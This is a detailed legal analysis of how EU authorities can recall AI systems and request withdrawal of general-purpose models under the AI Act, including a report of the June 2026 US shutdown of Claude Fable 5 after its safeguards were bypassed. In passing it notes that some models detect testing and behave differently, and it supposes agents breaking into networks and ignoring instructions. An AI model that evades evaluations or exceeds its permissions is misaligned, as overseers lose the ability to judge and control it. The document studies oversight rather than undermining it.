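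Certain high-risk systems, at present mainly biometric ones, may need an independent assessment before sale. The AI Office is responsible for that assessment for systems it supervises, although notified bodies carry it out on the Commission's behalf. Providers of these high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the Office, which then informs the relevant national authority. Both tasks will matter little until the high-risk rules apply.

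### Notice to national authorities

Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to tell a country's market surveillance authority what it intends to do before it prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market. For an EU-wide order, the Office would have to notify authorities in all 27 member states.

National authorities cannot veto the AI Office's decision. Article 75(1d) gives them no formal right to object, whereas other countries can object to a national authority's provisional measures under Article 79. The Office must consult national authorities only "where appropriate". Article 75(1d) also sets no waiting period, so the Office could presumably send the notices one day and issue its order the next, although that would leave the authorities little time to warn hospitals, schools and other users of the system.

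Even when the AI Office acts, national authorities must assist it with inspections and other enforcement measures in their territory, and they can investigate on its behalf. If the Office's action involves access to a public body's data or AI system, the national authority must assist.

### Can it order a recall without preliminary findings?

Articles 75a to 75c give the AI Office two ways to order a recall, although they do not mention recalls explicitly. It could include a recall among the "necessary measures" in a non-compliance decision under Article 75c, after sending preliminary findings. It could also demand a recall as a corrective measure under Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, and that provision does not require preliminary findings.

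According to Recital 33 in the preamble to the Omnibus, the Office may not use a general power to "circumvent" the limits in the new articles when those articles specify a related type of power. It may rely on the general power if the new articles do not specify that type of power, and the recital gives Article 16(3) as an example.

This helps the AI Office, and so does the wording of Article 75c. The article requires preliminary findings before "a decision pursuant to paragraph 1", meaning a non-compliance decision. It lists these decisions separately from corrective measures under Article 16 among the acts that a periodic penalty can enforce, so legislators apparently regarded them as different acts. Article 75(1d) also refers to decisions to withdraw or recall a system without linking them to Article 75c.

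The lab could reply that an authority may demand measures under Article 16(3) only after finding that a product breaks the rules or endangers its users. To have the chatbot recalled for breaking Article 5, the Office must therefore first find a breach. Recital 33 lists the power to find non-compliance among those that the new articles specify and constrain, so ordering the recall under Article 16(3) would be a circumvention that the recital forbids. Article 79 would not avoid this problem, because it also requires a finding of breach.

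An order based on danger alone would avoid this objection, but the AI Office has an even weaker claim to that power than national authorities do. Article 75a refers to Article 16(3), which lists the measures, but not to Article 16(1), which sets the conditions for using them, or to Article 19 on serious risks. The Office would have to argue that it has these powers indirectly, through Article 74 of the AI Act.

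The AI Office can probably order a recall without preliminary findings. Recital 33 is not binding, but courts use recitals to interpret a law, and this one refers directly to the provision in dispute. The lab's reading would also leave Article 16(3) with little purpose, at least in cases about a breach.

The Office could defend using Article 16(3) most easily if it had to act quickly to stop continuing harm, and least easily if it had investigated for a year, prepared a case under Article 75c and then switched to avoid waiting for the lab's reply. The lab would normally have a right to be heard before an Article 16(3) order too, so the dispute is about how much it learns of the case against it and how fully it can respond. The Office might send preliminary findings whenever it has time, to avoid losing in court on this point.

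### The procedural rules are still in draft

The Commission published a draft implementing regulation for these cases on 12 October 2026. It was open for comments until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year. The matching rules for models came earlier, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Proceedings Regulation, dated 20 July.

The draft has only nine articles, which according to Rijo cover access to the Commission's evidence, the protection of business secrets, and the time limits for imposing and collecting fines. It is therefore unlikely to settle whether a recall requires preliminary findings. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

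Article 75c gives the AI Office five years to use its powers under that article. The draft lists six investigative steps that would each restart the period, up to a total of ten years. These limits matter mainly for fines on past conduct. If a breach continues, the five years do not begin until it stops, so a lab that is still selling an unlawful chatbot cannot use the time limit to avoid an order.

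The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supports the draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš, asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. That protection could affect how many cases the AI Office discovers. A start-up that depends on a lab's model may know more about the model's faults than any regulator, but it has little reason to report them if the lab could tell from the file who had complained.

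Articles 75a to 75c do not require the AI Office to wait for this regulation before opening a case. But without it, the Office and the company would have to settle the details of access to the evidence case by case.

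## How can the Commission remove a general-purpose model?

To remove a lab's model from the European market, and not only its chatbot, the Commission has to use Article 93 of the AI Act. The article lets the Commission "request" that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and sets few conditions for doing so. If the provider refuses, the Commission can only fine the provider and cannot take the model down itself.

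Perez compared 40 AI laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found no binding provision for stopping a general-purpose model other than the AI Act's.

### Who can act against a model

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V of the Act, which contains the duties of model providers. It also requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*).

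A national authority cannot use Chapter V to order a provider to change or withdraw a model. If an authority investigating a tutoring app traces a fault to the underlying model, it can ask the Commission to use its powers, provided that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Article 88 does not oblige the Commission to agree, and it sets no deadline for an answer. Companies that build products on the model can also complain to the AI Office.

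A lab might try to avoid the Commission's powers by selling its model only outside Europe. The Future of Life Institute argues that the lab could still be covered if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, because Recital 97 extends Chapter V to models that form part of an AI system. This interpretation is untested.

### Three kinds of measure

Suppose a lab releases a model with systemic risk, and security researchers discover that it can break into hospital networks with little help from its user. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate":

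- **Compliance:** the provider must take measures to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54. These include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for foreign providers, a representative in the EU.
- **Mitigation:** the provider must reduce a risk, for example by adding filters. The Commission can request this only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
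- **Removal:** the provider must restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Compliance requests do not cover Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. If the lab had skipped its safety tests, the Commission could not use a compliance request to make it run them. It could instead fine the lab, request removal, or evaluate the model and then request mitigation. Leaving out Article 55 may have been an oversight, but it gives the Commission more reason to rely on the removal power.

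Before making any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. In the hospital case, the lab might offer to let only vetted security firms use the model's hacking abilities. The Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

This procedure resembles the one for AI systems in Article 75b but is narrower. Only providers of models with systemic risk can give binding commitments, and only to reduce that risk. The provider of a model without systemic risk could promise to publish a missing summary of its training data, but Article 93 would not let the Commission make the promise binding.

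It is also less clear what happens to a provider that breaks a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", whereas a commitment is something the provider offers. Under its Proceedings Regulation, the European Commission can reopen a closed fining case when a provider breaks a binding commitment, but it would still need one of the grounds in Article 101 to impose a fine. It could argue that the provider had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk, or it could formally request the promised measure and fine the provider for refusing. For AI systems, breaking a binding commitment is itself a ground for a fine.

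The AI Office also holds less formal "technical compliance dialogues", which began in 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Talks would therefore probably come before a removal request, although Article 93 does not require them.

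### When can the Commission request removal?

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider for better filters, but Article 93 does not mention one as a condition for asking the provider to withdraw the model. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Commission can therefore request withdrawal without an evaluation.

The Commission could argue that removal is a free-standing power. Legislators attached a condition to mitigation but none to removal in the next line, which suggests the omission was deliberate. They also knew how to prescribe a sequence of steps. Article 79 requires national authorities to give a company time to fix its system before they ban it, but Article 93 has no equivalent.

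*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives this view some support. It notes that the Act expressly tasks national authorities with measures such as a recall after a serious incident involving a high-risk system, while similar action against a model with systemic risk "is left to the Commission's discretion". That comparison mainly concerns whether the Commission has to act, and does not settle what it must show if it chooses to.

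The lab would reply that the three measures are in order of severity, so removal must be a last resort. Otherwise the Commission could avoid the evaluation requirement by requesting the model's withdrawal without an evaluation, then offering to drop the request if the lab improved its filters.

This is a good argument against a completely free-standing power, but it does not show that the Commission must always try the milder measures first. If criminals were already using the model to shut down hospitals, and the lab admitted that no filter worked, asking it for mitigation would only waste time.

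The better reading relies on proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive compared with the benefit. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" already contains most of this test. The Commission would not have to try filters before requesting withdrawal, but it would have to explain why filters would not be enough. In practice, it would often need an evaluation to show this, though a serious incident or the lab's own test results might sometimes be sufficient. This reading fits the wording and stops the Commission from using removal to avoid the conditions for mitigation.

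Article 93 does not specify what the measure must be necessary for. The purpose is probably to enforce Chapter V, since Article 88 gives the Commission its powers for that reason. Removal would then have to end a breach of the provider's duties or reduce a systemic risk. For example, the Commission could not use Article 93 to withdraw a model over its provider's breach of competition law.

The Commission may not always need a breach, since it can request mitigation based only on a serious concern about systemic risk. Whether a breach is required will seldom matter for the most capable models, because a lab that leaves a serious risk unaddressed is probably also breaching its duty to reduce such risks. The Commission may therefore be able to act in some cases where national authorities cannot. For example, if the household agent's tendency to break into other companies' servers came from its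 model, and that model was capable enough to threaten networks across Europe, the Commission could request changes to the model or its removal.

### Does the power cover ordinary models?

Article 93 probably also allows the Commission to request the removal of a model without systemic risk. Its first paragraph refers to "providers" and "the model" without any limit, while the paragraph on binding commitments is expressly about models with systemic risk, which suggests that legislators narrowed the article only where they meant to. The duties covered by a compliance request also apply to models without systemic risk, so the article as a whole cannot be only about systemic risk.

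However, the Commission would rarely be able to justify such a request. If the model posed no systemic risk, its main reason would be a breach of the provider's duties on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. If a small provider refused to publish a summary of its training data, for example, the Commission would be expected to ask for the summary first and then consider a fine. Withdrawal might be proportionate if the provider still refused, but a court could easily decide that a fine was enough. The Act does allow removal over paperwork for high-risk systems, under Article 83.

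### Is a "request" an order?

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to remove its own model. Article 79 lets a national authority go further with an AI system and prohibit its supply. News reports have overstated the Commission's power. For example, the headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, suggests that the Commission can shut a model out of the market.

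The request is binding in effect because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to comply. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 93 contains no express duty to obey, unlike the articles on requests for information and for access to a model. It suggests that the duty comes from Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission. The threat of a fine does not settle whether the provider can challenge the request in court.

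The Proceedings Regulation uses the stronger word "order" for emergencies. It allows the Commission to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market.

### What if the provider refuses?

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion, that is about €2.2 billion. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million. Article 101 does not include the lower limit that smaller companies get in cases about AI systems, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover. This is unlikely because the fine must be proportionate.

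The Commission can request removal before it opens a fining case. If the provider refuses, the Commission must open proceedings, send preliminary findings and give the provider an opportunity to be heard before it can impose a fine. Without an interim measure, the model can stay on the market during this process.

A daily penalty would put more pressure on the provider, but the Commission does not appear able to impose one. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only once, in a sentence about how to set the amount of a fine. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that neither Article 101 nor the draft Proceedings Regulation set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for such penalties. The EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act both have express rules on periodic penalties. Uuk asked the Commission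 to fill the gap, but the final regulation mentions these penalties only in its rules on time limits.

The Commission could argue that these references would be pointless if it had no power to impose the penalties. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and here even the maximum is missing. As a result, a lab can face daily penalties for refusing to fix its chatbot, but not for refusing to withdraw the more dangerous model it runs on.

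A provider might therefore decide that refusing is cheaper than complying. If the company with a turnover of €73 billion earned a tenth of that in the EU, one more year of sales there would bring in €7.3 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. The Commission could probably make a new request and fine the company again if it refused, but each fine would require new preliminary findings. The company might also object that it was being punished twice for the same conduct.

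### Can the Commission remove the model itself?

The Act's rules on model providers do not empower the Commission to seize servers, disable a model or have a website blocked. National authorities can require that access to a dangerous AI system be restricted, but this power does not extend to models. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the restriction can include the programming interfaces through which customers reach the system.

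The Commission also has no right to enter a provider's premises when supervising a model. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview from before the Omnibus, noted that the Commission could not directly carry out inspections or interviews in such cases. The Omnibus added inspection powers, but only for AI systems.

*Regulating AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, who explains that the Commission cannot use physical coercion itself and needs national authorities for that. The Commission can pressure a company through penalties. National police would be of little help, because Article 93 does not provide for anyone other than the provider to switch off a model, and the servers may well be outside Europe.

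The Commission therefore depends on fines and on being able to collect them. The European Commission's Proceedings Regulation gives it five years to collect them and allows for help from member states. Fines would be a serious threat to a large company with offices and customers in Europe, but much less of a threat to a provider that has no European assets and offers its model as a download.

### What providers promise to do unasked

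Many providers have promised in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a request. The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. By early 2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Meta had refused to sign.

For models with systemic risk, Measure 4.1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It usually does this by defining measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The lab in the hospital example might set a level at which a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate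 the model or its safeguards fail.

Measure 4.2 then commits the signatory to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must:

- keep the model off the market, restrict it (for example through its licence), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
- add safeguards
- assess the risks again before proceeding.

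The promise covers more than Article 93 because it applies to developing and using a model as well as supplying it. It could require a lab to stop work on a model the lab had never released, which the Commission could not request under Article 93.

The main weakness, as Perez points out, is that the signatory itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. A lab losing customers to a rival has an incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

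By the time a lab puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions came about and the lab did nothing, the Commission could cite the report to support a removal request. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, signatories must also propose regulatory action after a serious incident, so the lab could be the first to suggest a withdrawal.

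The Code is not law, so the Commission cannot fine a lab just for breaking Measure 4.2. It would have to show a breach of the Act, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission has announced it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Providers that have not signed must show compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 93 applies to them in the same way.

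### Open-source and older models

The Commission's options depend on the kind of model:

| Model | Duties it can enforce | Likely use of Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, open-source or not | All duties in Chapter V | All three kinds of request, and binding commitments |
| Without systemic risk, not open-source | Documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative | Compliance; removal only in extreme cases |
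| Without systemic risk, open-source | Mainly the copyright policy and training summary | Compliance with those few duties; removal hardly ever |
| On the market before 2 August 2025 | None until 2 August 2027 | Probably none until then |

The open-source exemption reduces the provider's duties, but Article 93 still covers the model. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. When an open-source model below the computing threshold turns out to be dangerous, the Commission could classify it as a systemic-risk model, if its capabilities justify that, and then use its full powers. By then, people might already have downloaded many copies.

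The grace period for older models is less clear. *Article 111*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires their providers to "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. The European Commission goes further in its answers to common questions, saying the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models.

The Commission could try to argue that Article 111 postpones only the providers' duties, not the Commission's power to act against a systemic risk. But it would then contradict its published explanation, which providers may have relied on. It would also find it hard to fine a provider for refusing to cooperate, since Article 111 also postpones that duty.

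This gap is becoming less important for the most capable models. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, and newer models are now more capable than all three. The gap matters more for older open-source models that companies still run. Article 111 ends the exemption for an old high-risk system once its design changes significantly, but it has no such rule for models. A provider that keeps updating a model from early 2025 could therefore argue that it is still the same model, and that the provider has until August 2027 to comply.

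## What would a withdrawal or recall stop in practice?

How much a withdrawal stops depends mainly on who has the model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. If the Commission asks the lab in the hospital example to withdraw its model and the lab obeys, access through the lab's own servers could end within hours. But copies that other people hold might keep running, and people outside the EU could go on using the model.

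### What the words mean for a model

The definitions of withdrawal and recall in the European Commission's *Article 3* do not include models. Article 93's other option, restricting "the making available on the market", is clearer because the definition of making available does include models.

The obvious solution is to adapt the definitions so that a lab withdraws a model by no longer supplying it to new customers in the EU, and recalls it by also disabling existing customers' access or copies.

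The distinction between withdrawal and recall is hard to apply to a model that runs on the lab's own servers, because the customer never holds a copy. If the lab is taken to supply the model once, when a customer opens an account, a withdrawal leaves existing customers connected. If it is taken to supply the model again with every answer, a withdrawal cuts everyone off and a recall adds nothing. The first reading fits the Act better, because under the Act, disabling a system that customers already use is a recall.

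The definition of recall also mentions only deployers. Many companies that get a model directly from a lab build products with it rather than just using it, so a recall of a model would have to include them to achieve much.

The vagueness of the word "recall" could help a lab avoid a fine. A lab that had only stopped new sales could deny negligence by saying it reasonably thought this was enough. The Commission would do better to list the accounts to close and the copies to delete than to order only a "recall".

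A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model should specify which versions it covers. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. A provider therefore could not escape a request by modifying and renaming the model. But a request that referred only to "the model" could also cover versions with much better safeguards.

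### Who could switch it off

If a model runs on the lab's own servers, only the lab needs to act. It can refuse requests from European accounts, cancel the keys that customers' software uses to connect, and remove the model from its chatbot. It might also have to stop some internal use, because the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its provider uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

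A model may run on a cloud company's servers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, was available through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on the day of its release, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The developer normally remains the provider in such cases, so the Commission would send its request to the developer. The cloud company is not a "distributor" of the model, because the Act uses that term only for AI systems. The developer would have to rely on its contract with the cloud company to make it act.

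A cloud company that runs the model as a service can remove it from its catalogue and end all its customers' access. If a customer has installed a copy on rented machines, the cloud company may not know which model is running, and the customer would have to delete the copy.

Some models reach users through another firm's product. The coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor both offered Fable 5, for example, according to the news site Outlook Respawn. If a product sends its requests to the lab's servers, the lab can cut it off without the product maker's help. But if the product contains its own copy of the model, as a factory machine without an internet connection might, the maker has to update or disable it. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over that maker unless the maker is also the model's provider.

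Foreign products complicate a withdrawal or recall. An American firm with European users might send all its requests to a lab's model from servers in Virginia, so the lab would see only one American customer. The lab could cut off the firm's users worldwide or ask the firm to block its European users.

Under the guidelines, as in the Future of Life Institute's view, a model can reach the EU market inside another company's product. The lab then counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, in which case the product's maker becomes the provider. If a lab added such an exclusion after a withdrawal, the Commission might therefore also be able to pursue any maker that ignored it.

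**Weights that people have downloaded.** The lab can delete its own files and ask public repositories to remove theirs, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. Willison (2026), a software programmer, describes running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on his laptop. A model run this way does not need its developer's servers.

Revoking the licence would probably not help much. The European Commission accepts a licence as open-source only if it lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model, though the Commission allows narrow restrictions for safety. Even if the lab could legally end the licence, it would have to find the people who ignored the revocation.

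Modified copies may need separate requests, because a company that changes a model significantly becomes the provider of the new version. As a rough threshold, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission expects this to be rare. Below that threshold, the original lab remains the provider of the modified copy, even though it no longer controls it.

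The powers are also hard to apply to companies that host an unmodified copy and sell access to it, since they did not develop the model. This matters most for the largest open models. Most people would use these through hosting companies because they need far more computing power than a laptop has, so a few hosting companies could end much of the use if they agreed to cut off access.

| Where the model runs | What would keep running | How the Commission could check |
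|---|---|---|
| The lab's servers | Service to customers outside the EU, and most internal use | Open test accounts in several EU countries and request the lab's access records. The lab might still offer the same model under another name, which outsiders would struggle to detect |
| A cloud company's servers | Copies that customers installed themselves | Search the cloud catalogues and ask the lab which companies received the weights |
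| Other firms' products | Products with their own copy, especially offline ones | Test the products and compare them with the lab's customer list |
| Downloaded weights | Nearly all existing copies | Search public repositories. Nobody can count the private copies |

### Outside the EU market

A request under Article 93 concerns the EU market, and the location of the servers does not by itself determine whether a model is on that market. A lab that serves customers in Paris from servers in Virginia is supplying its model in the EU. If a lab uses a data centre in Frankfurt only to serve customers in Brazil, it is probably not supplying the model in the EU through that data centre, so it could leave those machines running.

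People in the EU could still reach the model. Some would use a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Others would open an account through a foreign subsidiary or pay a foreign firm to run the model and send them the results.

That last route might still involve the Act. Article 2, in the text from Osborne Clarke, covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. *Regulating AI Agents* extends this rule to models, but the provision mentions only AI systems. An authority might therefore have a case against the foreign firm's system, but the Commission would have none against the model on this ground.

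The territorial limit matters even more when the danger crosses borders. If the lab withdrew its hospital-hacking model only in the EU, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. The hospital's security team would also lose a tool for finding weaknesses before the criminal does. A European withdrawal works much better against harms to the model's users, such as those caused by bad medical advice.

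### Products that lose their model

Withdrawing the lab's model does not make the start-up's tutoring app unlawful. If the app depends on the lab's servers, it stops working until the start-up finds another model. If the app has its own copy of the model, the start-up could keep selling the app, and a national authority could stop the sales only if it had grounds to act against the app itself.

For most products, the maker can replace the model without a formal reassessment but must still comply with the prohibitions and the transparency duties. The maker of the photo app, for example, would have to check that the new image model does not readily undress people in photos and that its pictures carry the required mark.

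Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 43 will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Replacing the model in a hiring tool would usually count as a substantial modification, because the provider tested the accuracy of the scores the old model produced. The provider could prepare by testing a second model in the original assessment and planning for the switch. Providers of hiring tools normally do the assessment themselves, so they would not have to wait for an outside body. If an employer replaced the model on its own, Article 25 could make the employer the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

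Replacing the model in an older tool might also count as a significant design change, which would end the tool's exemption from the high-risk rules. Withdrawing one popular model could therefore bring many older tools under those rules at once, while their makers were hurrying to get them working again.

### The American shutdown of June 2026

The United States has already forced a leading model offline, though under export law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

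A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials said hours of talks had failed to persuade Anthropic. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

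The Commerce Department's order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Steptoe explains that American law treats giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the order had not told it to do. Its other models stayed available.

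Developers' automated work stopped halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The consultancy Forrester thinks businesses suffered little because most had not yet built anything important on the three-day-old model. Removing a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

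Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Canada and several European countries called the episode a "wake-up call". Their countries had no say in the decision that cut off their access.

On 26 June, the government let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had to restore access on the cloud platforms separately.

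By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique Amazon reported, and the filter blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company maintained that the technique had exposed no unusual danger, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

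Access ended quickly because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every route to the models. If Anthropic had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept running despite the same order.

An EU request would probably not cause a worldwide shutdown. Its effect would depend on where the lab supplies the model. A lab can estimate users' locations from payment details and internet addresses, and Anthropic was already blocking users in countries that the United States regards as adversaries. But these checks are imperfect, and a lab that feared a fine might block more people than necessary.

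Because a shutdown can freeze work partway through, how it is carried out matters too. Perez compares some shutdowns to those in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. If an AI agent loses its model while moving a hospital's patient records, some of them could go missing. The Commission could ask the lab to refuse new tasks first and let running ones reach a safe point, unless the running tasks were themselves the danger.

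Perez also points out that laws on stopping AI rarely explain when a system may return. Article 93 doesn't explain this either, so the Commission would need to state in its request what the lab must fix or prove before it can supply the model again.

### Milder measures

Blocking one function is often enough if the lab can separate the dangerous ability from the model's other abilities. Fable 5's new filter did this, and sent blocked requests to an older model so that users still got an answer. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but that inconvenience alone would hardly justify withdrawing the whole model.

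Limiting who can use the model makes more sense when the same ability is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others. Security teams need to find flaws in hospital networks, and a filter that stops criminals from doing this might also stop the security teams. The lab could restrict the model to organisations it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but this might exclude smaller firms and independent researchers.

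If an update caused the problem, the lab could return to an earlier version. This would keep customers' products working, as long as the old version does not have the same fault and the lab can still run it.

The Commission could also stop new sales but leave existing customers connected, which would be a withdrawal without a recall. That might suit a model that gives unreliable medical advice but that hospitals cannot replace quickly. It would work poorly against hacking, because the hackers might already have accounts.

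The lab or the product's maker could remove particular permissions from an agent, which Perez calls a "soft" stop. The household agent could then keep drafting emails but not pay bills or run programs.

Removing the whole model is easier to defend when these measures have failed or clearly would fail, for example because the model ignores its instructions in many kinds of work and no filter covers them all. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* likewise treats withdrawal and recall as "measures of last resort" in guidance adapted from an international standard on recalling consumer products.

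The Commission has fewer choices when a model's weights are open, because anyone with a copy can remove the filters and ignore limits on who may use the model. Often the Commission could only ask the lab to stop further downloads. That could achieve a lot in the first hours after a release, but a year later most people who wanted the model would already have it, and a court might doubt that the request was proportionate.

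## What evidence does an order need?

A provider that challenges a withdrawal in court would dispute the evidence behind it. Most orders against AI systems require proof that the system breaks the Act. The Commission may be able to act against a general-purpose model on a well-supported concern, even if the model has not harmed anyone. But good evidence may be hard to get, because some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

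### From suspicion to proof

Each step towards an order has its own threshold:

| Step | Threshold | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific panel alerts the AI Office to a dangerous model | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level | A specific danger, and facts that point to it |
| A national authority evaluates a system | "Sufficient reason to consider" that it presents a risk | Signs of possible harm, but no sign of a breach |
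| The AI Office opens a formal investigation of a system | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach | Facts that point to a breach of a particular rule |
| An authority orders a company to correct or remove a system | A finding that the system breaks the Act | Proof of the breach |
| A national authority bans a system that poses a serious risk | An "appropriate risk assessment" | Evidence of how bad the harm could be and how likely it is |
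| The Commission requests mitigation of a model | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Results from the Commission's own evaluation |
| The Commission requests removal of a model | "Necessary and appropriate" | Reasons why a milder measure would not be enough |
| The Commission orders an interim measure against a model | "Prima facie finding" of a breach, and urgency | Evidence that shows a breach at first sight, and a risk of serious damage |

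A national authority can evaluate a system simply because it seems dangerous, under the European Commission's *Article 79*. The AI Office can open a formal investigation only if it suspects a breach, according to the amendments by the European Parliament and Council. If a lab's chatbot seemed dangerous but lawful, the Office could probably evaluate it under Article 79, using the powers it borrows from national authorities.

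The amendments also set two thresholds for a national authority that wants the AI Office to examine a system. If the authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, it can submit a reasoned request, which triggers the four-month deadline for an answer. If it has only "reason to suspect" a breach, it can still send a request, but no deadline applies.

"Serious and substantiated concern" seems to require more than suspicion but less than proof. The Commission would need test results that support its concern, but it would not have to prove that the harm will happen. A "prima facie finding" also requires less than full proof. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that such a finding does not need to be as certain as a final decision.

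The authority must prove a breach, but the Act makes companies produce much of the evidence. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a hiring tool will have to keep technical documentation and show on request that the tool complies. If the provider has no record of testing the tool's accuracy, the authority can rely on that breach without proving that the tool rejects the wrong people.

National authorities can use almost anything as evidence. The Market Surveillance Regulation, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), mentions documents, statements and "any intelligence", in any format, so a leaked email or a researcher's screen recording could support a case. Inspectors can also obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works. They could test a chatbot through an ordinary customer account, so that the company could not give them a safer version than the one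 customers use.

The AI Office has the same power to test products undercover. The new articles do not extend the rule on evidence to it, but this probably makes little difference, since EU courts generally accept any lawful evidence and judge it by its reliability.

### How the authorities find out

**Incident reports.** Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories to make these reports. For high-risk systems, the version of Article 73 in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines.

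| Incident | High-risk system | Model covered by the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of the law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, for example to health or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

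These are maximum periods, counted from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. The company cannot wait for proof that its AI caused it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes that the Code's two-day deadline also applies when a model is only "reasonably suspected" of causing a disruption.

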